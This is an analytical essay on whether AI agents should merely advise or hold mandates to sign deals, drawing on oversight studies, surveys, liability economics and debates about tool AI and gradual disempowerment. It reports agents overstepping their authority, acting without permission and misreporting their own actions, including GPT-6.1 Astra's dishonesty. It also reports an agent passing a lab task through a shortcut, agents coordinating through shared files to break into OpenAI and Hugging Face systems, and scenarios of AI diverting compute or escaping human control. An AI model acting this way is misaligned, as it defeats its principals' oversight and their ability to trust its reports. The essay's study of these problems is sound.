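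For the owner of the candle firm, knowledge would include knowing that agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. Observation would mean seeing every supplier the agent contacted, not just the one it chose. The owner has control if they can require three quotes before any order, and can intervene if the draft arrives while there is still time to use another supplier. An "approve" button only lets the owner intervene, and only if the quote hasn't almost expired.

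Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

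A reviewer can also do a lot of checking and still miss a problem. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) oversaw a coding agent, ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They believed they had checked enough. Similarly, an owner can confirm the price, quantity and delivery date without learning that the agent asked only one supplier.

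More information can make human review worse if it is raw. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people would read that much before signing an order for boxes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

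Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Some of the most useful oversight may happen before there is anything to sign. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also oversaw agents by setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent.

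A company can also save its reviewers' attention for the cases that need it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the study automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to humans. The candle firm's agent might reorder plain boxes alone and ask for a signature when a supplier is new or a price looks odd. How well this works depends on whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that confidently misread 100 gift boxes as 1,000 would place the order without asking.

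## Why might AI agents stay advisers?

AI agents might keep to advising and drafting for several reasons, even if human review catches few errors. People say they want the final word, counterparties want someone to hold responsible, and agents still overstep their limits. Some acts count only when a particular person performs them, and one researcher argues that developers should train agents to leave commitments to their users. Most of these reasons are better arguments for limiting what an agent may commit to than for requiring a person to sign every deal.

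### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each read nine scenarios drawn at random from a pool of 45, one for each area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over emotional support. People were divided on personal finance, where 17% of answers gave the AI the whole task and 19% gave it none.

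In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, some people wanted an AI agent to prepare an action but leave the final decision to them. One participant wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers call this "bounded autonomy" and present it as a recurring preference, but their count gives it only modest support. Of 2,156 written answers, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action, and only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or a final say for the human. Some people may have taken the final say for granted and not mentioned it. The survey also asked this question only of people who wanted at least a little AI help, so the answers leave out the most reluctant.

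Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offer a cleaner comparison, because their 121 participants considered the same tasks at two levels of authority. The participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

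Participants then chose advisers for six new tasks, including responding to an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job applicants. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf in the same six tasks. The figure for drafting was 27%, but the drafting tasks were different (replies to friends who wanted advice), so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

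The choice of adviser changed as well. When participants were deciding only whom to ask, they most often picked the adviser that used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite choice (40%, against 31% and 29% for the others). That lead disappeared when they chose advisers for the new tasks. Perhaps people like to hear the other side from an adviser they can ignore, but less so from one that will affect the outcome. The change may also have occurred because participants had not seen what the advisers would say about the new tasks.

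All these choices were hypothetical, and stated preferences may shift once people use an agent and nothing goes wrong. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after adjusting for other factors. This difference is small, and it may exist because people who like the idea of automating a task try it first. Claude Code users provide better evidence of a shift, since they let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often once they are experienced. However, players in the chip game had tried both kinds of help for real money, and 44% would have chosen the drafting help again, compared with 19% for the Delegate.

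Trust explains much, but not all, of what people will delegate. In the survey, people who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers accounted for their trust in the AI. Making agents more reliable would not address that worry.

### Someone to hold responsible

Nobody can sue, fire or shame an AI agent. A purchasing manager is more careful about signing a two-year contract because the firm can dismiss them for a bad one, and word may get around the trade. At a panel on diplomacy in February 2026, Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, warned that large language models are opaque and cannot on their own provide the accountability that high-stakes negotiations need (Digital Watch, *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, 2026).

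This argument is weaker for ordinary debts, because the principal is usually liable whether or not anyone signed. A supplier would rather pursue the firm than the purchasing manager, who rarely owes the firm's debts personally. Within the firm, the manager can answer for the agent's mandate instead of for each order.

The reply is weaker where responsibility depends on what a person knew, as with an executive who certifies a company's accounts. If the executive approved a mandate in January and an agent issued a false statement in June, the executive can truthfully say they had never seen it. The company may still have to pay compensation, but no individual has knowingly done wrong. Lawmakers could punish careless supervision, though that would usually be a lesser offence than fraud. Boards and regulators therefore have a reason to keep requiring signatures on statements that others rely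 on, even if they drop them for purchases.

### Agents that overstep their limits

A mandate protects the principal only if the agent stays within it. On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had and had not done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

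These faults are worse together, because an owner who never learns of an unauthorised order can't cancel it in time. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so greater skill does not guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

Agents already in use have similar faults. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 reported failures and sort them into 23 types. About 15.7% of the failures concerned the limits of the agent's authority, most commonly doing work outside the task (7.5% of all failures) and taking consequential actions without asking (4.2%). In one case, a user wanted the agent only to make recommendations, but it started rewriting the content itself. In a further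 10.3% of the failures, agents misreported their own actions, for example by saying they had updated a file when they had not.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often an agent exceeds its authority. People tend to post about unusual or annoying failures, and many of the posts came from coding communities. The 15.7% also includes a few complaints about agents that asked for permission too often, which is the opposite problem.

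Mittal and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents to judge five of the 23 types of failure each. Of the 17 who judged the bypassing of security controls, five had experienced it. The 17 rated its severity at 4.24 out of 5, the highest of any type. Across all types, the failures that users considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. The candle firm's owner would probably notice an order for 1,000 gift boxes when the bill arrived, but might not notice that the purchasing agent had given another agent access to the firm's trade account.

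This is an argument for waiting until agents improve, and there are signs that they are. Complaints that an agent had ignored instructions or departed from an agreed plan fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7% over the 18 months. Part of that fall may only reflect growth in other complaints, since more users reported that agents wasted time and money. Mittal and colleagues report no significant trend in failures involving the limits of an agent's authority, and those failures matter more for commitments.

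Bad experiences don't seem to put users off for long. In one study, those who had been through a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. But all 73 participants were still using agents, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up after an expensive mistake.

A developer's safety delay can also be short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) notes that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month, though its release does not prove that it stays within its authority. Some limits also don't depend on the agent's good behaviour, since a bank can enforce a spending cap whatever the agent tries. The candle firm relies on the agent itself only for limits that no outside system can check, such as an instruction never to promise a supplier future business.

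### Treaties, laws and verdicts

Some commitments count only if an authorised person makes them. A treaty binds a state when someone entitled to represent the state consents to it, a bill becomes law through the votes of legislators, and a jury's verdict has to come from the jurors. Skill does not give anyone this authority. Even the best lawyer cannot deliver a verdict without being on the jury, and neither could an AI agent with flawless judgment.

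The people building AI tools for diplomats seem to accept this. Digital Watch reports that all the speakers at the February panel, which introduced a Belfer Center project on AI in negotiation called MOVE 37, agreed on keeping human authority central. This is some evidence of what practitioners want, but weaker evidence of what governments will do in ten years, since the speakers were there to present AI as an aid to negotiators.

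An example from the same panel shows how a human could sign an agreement without deciding most of its terms. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, described the negotiations over its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments. She said that AI could have helped by mapping each country's position. Suppose that an agent did this, then predicted which wording each country would accept and drafted the compromise. The ambassadors would still have to approve the text, but few of them could check the agent's reading of 55,000 comments. If they approved the draft unchanged, the agent would have decided most of its content.

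Institutions can keep a formal approval step long after the decision has moved elsewhere. In the United Kingdom, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and Parliament has long made the actual decision.

Whether it matters that a person merely approves an AI's output depends on why the act needs a person. If the purpose is to settle who is bound, a signature is enough, even if the signer has read nothing. But a defendant is owed a verdict from people who have weighed the evidence. Jurors who simply followed an app's recommendation would fail the defendant, even if nobody found out. Courts sometimes consider how a decision was actually made rather than who formally made it, as the EU's Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA* when it treated a credit score as the real decision.

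The legitimacy argument is therefore strong only for a small class of acts, though these include some of the most serious commitments, such as a treaty of alliance or a prison sentence. The argument hardly applies to commerce, where a company can let almost anyone or anything order its supplies.

### The case for leaving commitments to the user

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that agents should leave certain decisions to people even when the agents are able to make them. The paper is mostly mathematical and compares how much work different systems need to reach the same result. A system has a better "grasp" of a task if it can do as well with less work, given the same information. A system with little grasp may still succeed through "grind", by using a great deal of computation.

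In a group of agents, some of that work goes into organising the group, and keeping records of who does what saves a lot of it. Suppose there are *n* workers and *n* roles, each worker suits exactly one role, and the group can only find out who suits what by trying. In the worst case, this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 trials, or 45 for ten workers. Once the group has recorded the result, it can fill any role in a single step. If newcomers then replace four of the workers, finding their places takes up to six more trials.

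Sunehag warns that such records can also preserve goals that no user assigned. Shared notes and roles carry commitments from one task to the next, and one of the goals may be to keep the group itself going. The paper's main example is an incident that OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in August 2026. During training and security tests, agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. Some agents found these notes, left their assigned tasks and joined collective projects, which led to a series of break-ins at OpenAI's own research systems and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely limited what they did.

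Sunehag concludes that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with the human user. An agent could still work for long stretches and direct other agents without asking at each step, within a mandate the user has approved. It would refer any commitment beyond that mandate back to the user. Sunehag would apply the same rule to robots and household devices, because requests passed from one device to another could otherwise gradually redirect their work towards purposes nobody had authorised.

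Under this rule, the candle firm's agent could keep buying plain boxes within its limits. If the supplier's agent proposed sharing a delivery van for a year, the candle firm's agent would take the proposal to the owner. The rule excludes open authority, since an agent could not widen its own limits, but the owner would not have to sign each order. The owner could also approve a very broad mandate. A further argument is therefore needed to show that agents should remain advisers in the strict sense.

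Sunehag also suggests that human direction can take fewer resources than letting agents organise themselves. When a person or a lead agent assigns the work, the other agents don't have to find partners and negotiate roles, though supervision and checking also take resources. The evidence is thin. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, on one security benchmark, four agents needed roughly twice as many tokens (units of text) as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed roughly twice as many as four. This shows that groups can use more tokens than a single agent, but it does not compare a human-directed group with one that organises itself.

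The July incident also took place in training and testing, where many of the agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. Agents that trade for rival firms may have less reason to join a common project. Developers also cannot yet assume they can train an agent to refer decisions back, since GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests partly because it went ahead without asking. Even if they could, they might not do it just because there is an argument that they should.

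### Which arguments survive better agents?

Better agents would weaken some of these arguments far more than others:

| Argument for persistence | Would better agents weaken it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People want the final word | Partly, because trust would grow | Drafting, for choices people care about |
| Someone must be responsible | Only a little; the law matters more | A named person for each mandate, and signatures on some statements |
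| Agents overstep their limits | Yes, if they become more obedient as well as more skilled | Waiting |
| Some acts need an authorised person | No | A human signature on a small class of acts |
| Agents should leave commitments to users | Mostly no | A mandate with limits that only a human can widen |

The argument from overstepping is the most likely to weaken, although GPT-6.1 Astra shows that greater skill alone won't make it go away. Sunehag's argument could even become stronger, since more capable agents would be better at organising around their own goals. But it is compatible with automated commitments within a mandate, and the argument from legitimacy applies to few commercial contracts. For everyday deals, the case for keeping agents as advisers permanently therefore rests mainly on what people prefer. Someone who enjoys choosing presents may never want to delegate it, but the owner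 of the candle firm is unlikely to mind an agent buying cardboard boxes.

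## Which competitive pressures favour dropping the signature?

A firm can easily keep signing its own deals while its rivals do the same. This becomes expensive once a competitor answers customers in seconds, takes orders that others have no time for, or charges less because it employs fewer reviewers. Speed, volume, cost and imitation of rivals all push firms from having agents draft agreements towards giving them a mandate to sign, though more in some markets than others. Most of the evidence concerns companies that automated a whole task, not ones that only dropped an approval step. Whether the change does harm depends largely on who pays for an agent's bad deals.

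### Offers that expire before a human answers

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, finds trucks for companies with goods to move. A customer who emails for a quote may settle with another broker while waiting. An employee used to take 17 to 20 minutes to reply, and an AI agent takes 32 seconds, according to FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* C.H. Robinson (2026) explains in slides from May that staff set a pricing strategy for each customer, the agent emails the quote, and staff give feedback afterwards. The agent therefore works under a mandate, if customers can hold the company to the price.

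Trucks can become scarcer and more expensive while a customer waits, so a quick quote may help both sides. A Microsoft customer story credits fast quotes with keeping business that delays might have lost, but doesn't say how much. It says responses used to take hours.

These figures overstate the case against a signature, because they compare a human who does everything with an agent that does everything. Suppose the agent drafted each quote in 32 seconds and a clerk approved it within two minutes. Customers would still hear back about seven times faster. The signature would add two minutes, not 20, if a clerk was free, though it might add five hours to a quote requested at three in the morning.

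Buyers' agents can create time pressure where none existed. In the simulated market where buyers' agents favoured the first reply, a seller who waited for a signature would have lost most orders to a quicker rival, even a more expensive one. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could start an arms race in response speed. But favouring the first reply is a fault in the buyers' agents that developers may fix. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents' choices, already requires a model to be free of this fault before its preferences can be measured.

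Speed matters most in automated trading, where prices change faster than anyone can read them. It also matters a good deal in freight. It matters little to the candle firm, whose suppliers keep their quotes open for a week, and even less to someone buying a warehouse.

### Deals too small to repay human time

C.H. Robinson answered about 65% of quote requests before it had the agent. It now answers all of them, according to MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Touts “Lean AI” Gains as Freight Demand Stays Muted*, an investor news item. For about a third of requests, then, the alternative to an unsigned quote was often no quote. Walmart's case is similar, because it automates negotiations with suppliers too numerous for its buyers to handle.

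According to the same article, the company handles about 37 million shipments and $23 billion of freight, or roughly $620 a shipment. It could clearly afford 50 cents for a clerk to read each quote, but it would probably not get its money back. If one quote in a hundred were bad and clerks were no more alert than Anthropic's coding testers, a bad quote would have to lose the company about $370 to justify a signature. A quote that is 20% too low on an average shipment loses about $124.

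Volume is therefore a strong pressure wherever a firm makes thousands of similar deals and can survive a mistake in any one of them. It hardly exists for mergers or treaties, because a company or a state concludes so few. Of the four pressures, this one is the best justified, since many of the small deals would not otherwise happen.

### Paying people to read

In McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, reports productivity gains of more than 40% since the end of 2022. The company has automated over three million shipping tasks, and its order-handling agents save 600 hours a day, equivalent to 75 eight-hour shifts. In a March statement, C.H. Robinson (2026) says hundreds of connected agents are lowering its cost of serving customers. All these figures come from the company, and they cover data entry as well as any decision-making. Nobody has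 published what a firm saves by removing only the final approval.

The saving from dropping the signature matters most in businesses with thin margins and many routine deals. It is trivial in a $50 million contract, where a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and reads for ten hours adds $10,000, or 0.02% of the price.

Review may become a larger share of the cost of using agents as they improve, even if reviewers' pay stays the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time and expertise, so checking becomes the main expense. Expertise may also become scarcer, because firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become senior reviewers. Experts who correct an agent's mistakes also produce data that helps to replace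 them.

A firm could use a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar models tend to share blind spots, so the second may approve the first one's errors. That danger is real, but Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. For some kinds of action, automated review may be both cheaper and better than human review.

### Doing what rivals do

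Shipping and logistics companies have been launching similar products. S&P Global (2025) reports that the freight software maker WiseTech was building a range of agents, the shipping line Maersk had released an AI customs tool, and a small company called ShipAngel was selling agents that can book shipments.

This looks like imitation, but the companies may have responded separately to the same savings. Clearer evidence of imitation would be a firm that dropped a signature without expecting to save money, because its investors or customers had begun to ask why it still had one. These reports contain no such case. But managers do watch each other. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

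Imitation is likely to be strongest where rivals can see each other's response times and buy agents from the same vendors. It should be weaker where contracts are private or where customers pay for personal attention, as at a private bank. Firms can also copy each other's safeguards. OpenAI advertises the security check on every purchase in its wallet, and if shoppers choose the wallet for that reason, other companies will want a check too.

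### A game with two firms

These pressures can lead firms to drop the signature even when they would prefer to keep it. Suppose two box suppliers compete for the same customers, and at first a human at each one approves every deal. A supplier that automates its commitments saves $1 million a year. If its rival still waits for signatures, it also takes $3 million of the rival's profit by answering faster. But its unreviewed deals create an expected harm of $5 million. The supplier bears a share *s* of that harm through refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation, while customers and other outsiders bear the rest.

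If the rival keeps its signature, a supplier gets 3 + 1 − 5*s* by automating and 0 by keeping its own. If the rival has already automated, there is no business left to take, so the supplier gets 1 − 5*s* by automating and loses 3 by keeping its signature. Automating is better by 4 − 5*s* in both cases, so it is each supplier's best choice whenever *s* is below 0.8.

With *s* at 0.4, the payoffs to one supplier are:

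| | Rival keeps the signature | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier keeps the signature** | 0 | −3 |
| **Supplier automates** | +2 | −1 |

Both suppliers automate, and each ends up with −1 when it could have had 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose as well. Once both suppliers have automated, neither takes business from the other, so each firm's automation saves 1 and causes a harm of 5, and the total falls by 4 per firm.

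The suppliers would welcome a way out only for some values of *s*:

| Share of the harm a supplier bears | Each supplier's best choice | Result for the suppliers | Change in the total, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Automate | Both gain | −4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Automate | Both lose | −4 |
| Above 0.8 | Keep the signature | No change | 0 |

When *s* is below 0.2, the suppliers have no reason to restrain themselves, because outsiders pay for nearly everything. Between 0.2 and 0.8, they might agree to keep their signatures. If *s* is 0.4, a supplier that breaks the agreement gains 2 once and then loses 1 in every later year, so the agreement can last if both suppliers value next year's money at least two-thirds as much as this year's. But each would need to know whether the other's staff still review the deals, and competition law may forbid such an agreement between rivals.

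Liability can make keeping the signature the better choice, whether or not a supplier's rival has automated. If courts or insurers raise *s* to 0.9, a supplier that automates alone gets 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, compared with 0 for keeping the signature. If its rival has automated, automating too yields −3.5, compared with −3 for keeping the signature.

Better agents can remove the problem. If unreviewed deals cause a harm of only 0.5, automation raises the total by 0.5 per firm, and the suppliers could compensate everyone they harm and still keep half of the saving. Whenever the harm is below the saving of 1, a rule requiring signatures would waste money.

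If the harm is between 1 and 4, full liability doesn't stop automation, even though automation lowers the total. For example, if the harm is 3 and the suppliers bear all of it, a supplier that automates alone still gains 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, but when both automate, each loses 2. The chance to take a rival's customers outweighs the damages. Preventing this would take a ban, or a charge of more than 1 on top of the damages.

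The numbers are invented, and the game leaves out any benefit to customers from faster service. If part of the 3 reflects such a benefit, automation lowers the total by less than the example suggests.

### How much of the harm do firms bear?

In ordinary purchases, a firm probably bears a large share of the cost of its agent's mistakes. A candle firm usually has to pay for boxes its agent ordered by mistake, so competition gives it little reason to accept more mistakes than the savings from dropping the signature justify. The firm's share is lower when the harm falls on other people, for example if an agent leaks customers' data or many trading agents sell at once.

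Catalini and colleagues include a similar quantity in their model, a "priced liability wedge" that measures how much the risk from unchecked work affects a firm's profits. As the wedge approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level. They recommend raising the wedge through liability and insurance.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that liability works only if someone can trace the harm. One bad order may involve a vendor's misleading page, the search that found it, a model that relied on it, a firm that gave the agent authority, and reviews so infrequent that the agent repeated the order forty times. Without a record of each step, a court can't divide the loss among the parties, and in practice *s* falls. *Delegation Rights* proposes a different incentive, under which the law would protect an agent's access to a user's online accounts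 only if the agent met verifiable safety and accountability requirements.

More rivals can make the problem worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps the whole saving in wages, but the workers it dismisses also stop buying from its rivals. With *N* equal firms, each one bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand. A monopolist would bear all of it and so automate the amount that is best for its owners. For one set of illustrative figures, two firms would automate one and a half times as much as would maximise their joint profits, and a very large number of firms would automate twice as much.

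The paper's model concerns layoffs, not contracts, but it has the same structure as the suppliers' game. In the layoff model, better AI widens the gap and voluntary agreements fail. Of the six policies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. The model leaves out the repeated dealings that might let two suppliers keep a bargain, so the result is more convincing for crowded markets than for markets with two or three large firms.

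Markets can also restrain AI agents. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models agents that divert some of a firm's computing power to tasks their owners never authorised. When many agents do this, useful computing becomes scarcer and each remaining unit earns more, which gives the agents a reason to return to authorised work if they care at all about the firm's profit. A shared risk of disaster weakens this restraint, because a disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' other rewards.

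Firms in Pinter's model ignore their own contribution to the shared risk, much as the box suppliers do, so they can invest too much in AI. In an example with two industries, though, one industry invests too little. Spending more on checks does not always help, but moving some money from AI capacity to checks can. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence because the models were estimating how much systems like themselves would misbehave.

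### Tool AI and its critics

People were debating whether competition would defeat purely advisory AI long before companies sold agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that worried about superintelligent machines. He thought the group had neglected a safer design, "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the answer, a step he thought programmers could simply leave out.

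Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be greedily ignoring common caution and would be unlikely to use the group's safety theories either, so security measures were needed to stop them. This treats the race as the work of a reckless few, but in the suppliers' game each firm that automates is acting sensibly given what the other may do. Karnofsky also expected people to let a tool skip some steps of human review once they had seen those steps work, which would gradually move the tool from advising to holding a mandate.

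The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. In the freight example, the agent takes 32 seconds and the clerk takes two minutes. The clerk's share of the total time grows as the agent gets faster. Making the agent ten times faster would cut the total only from 152 seconds to about 123, while removing the clerk would cut it to 32.

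Gwern gives the example of chess, where teams of a human and a computer once beat computers playing alone because the human chose well among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess shows that human approval can stop improving results. But it has one agreed goal and no bystanders to harm, so the same may not be true of a long-term supply contract.

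Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can always copy a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle who should sign, because an AI system can choose its own training examples and still need approval to order a box. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure would remain.

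### From falling behind to losing control

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extended the argument from single firms to the whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, companies buy software that recommends decisions, and managers gradually let it run the business. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones negotiate faster and begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve human interests, but goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people object, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to live.

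Critch tells the story in three versions that end the same way, changing whether managers or engineers are automated first and whether banks keep up. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Likewise, making one company cautious would achieve little while competition kept rewarding the others. In one version, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind.

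Others in the discussion that followed asked why a fully automated company would harm its owners if its AI faithfully served them. This is a good objection to the last part of the story but a weaker one to the earlier parts, because a company can serve its shareholders well and still leave outsiders to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that economies and states mostly serve people at present because both need human work. Wages give people money to spend, and governments depend on taxpayers. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and so does much of people's influence, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

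"Gradual Disempowerment" names four incentives to replace people with AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that give it up. AI can be copied instantly, whereas training an expert takes years. Regulation and taxes fall more heavily on human labour than on software. And people stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. In the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

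Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses would reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Signatures play only a small part in this, since a purchasing manager who can no longer approve orders for boxes can still vote. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions to AI, including the choice of suppliers, and firms would probably begin with small commitments.

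### What has happened since

Karnofsky and Gwern were both partly right. The first widely used language models were chatbots, which mostly advised. Catalini and colleagues suggest this was because people can check a chat reply or a picture in seconds. Developers then built agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are building them because users want them and it makes business sense.

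Automation has advanced furthest where the four pressures are strong and mistakes do little harm. Coding agents now often run with an automated check in place of approval prompts, and freight agents send out prices on their own. In consumer shopping, where most people are rarely in a hurry and make few purchases, the user usually still has to tap to approve. This pattern suggests that competition is driving automation in particular markets rather than across the whole economy, though agents have had only a few years to spread.

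Experiments also suggest that delegation can help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups reached the target more often when members chose or programmed an agent in advance, perhaps because the agent kept to its plan when a human might have reacted angrily. Most participants still said they would rather play the game themselves, and the gains were very unequal. In other experiments in the review, people were more willing to cheat through an agent. Removing a human from each decision can therefore make competition gentler or nastier, depending on what people tell their agents to do.

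### Could governments and large firms hold back?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, replied to Critch in the discussion of the 2021 essay. He argued that power is concentrated enough for a handful of governments, along with the companies under their authority, to force a slowdown. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else.

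Shulman also thought governments would have the motive to intervene. They regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction, and the nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another. If AI systems are honest enough not to hide a coming disaster, AI advisers far more capable than any human would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch's story requires those advisers to fail badly for both companies and governments. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably would not. The argument would also weaken if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

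Critch replied that there was at least a 10% chance this century of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction, with each culture giving up control over its technology until it was too late. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single power or system at no more than about 3%. Both estimates are personal judgments rather than the output of a model, and both had fallen over the previous three years as researchers discussed the dangers more openly and governments pressed for regulation.

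Another participant doubted that leaders would know when their AI advisers were wrong, since systems that excel at many tasks may still judge a conflict poorly. One story in that debate, about a "flash war" between military AI systems, depends partly on this problem.

Shulman's reply is persuasive about dangers that are enormous and visible in advance. In November 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping it, but it shows that rivals can agree on a limit. The reply is less persuasive about harms that build up from millions of small contracts, because no single contract would prompt heads of state to meet. The reply also depends on advisers being honest, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because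 the model was not always honest about what it had done.

Governments can stop a race inside one industry without a treaty. Critch cites Will Hunt's 2020 research on aviation, which found that companies have sometimes raced to the top on safety and that competition works differently in different industries. Autopilots have long flown most of a typical airline journey, and pilots are expensive, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets. The rule binds every airline, so none can win customers by removing a pilot. In the suppliers' game, such a rule removes the chance to gain 3. Similarly, no listed American firm can get ahead by letting an agent certify its accounts.

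Such rules can outlast their usefulness. Gwern questions whether human pilots still make flying safer on balance, given how many accidents now involve human error. Rules also work best when a regulator can see whether firms obey. Counting the pilots in a cockpit is much easier than finding out whether a clerk read an order before approving it.

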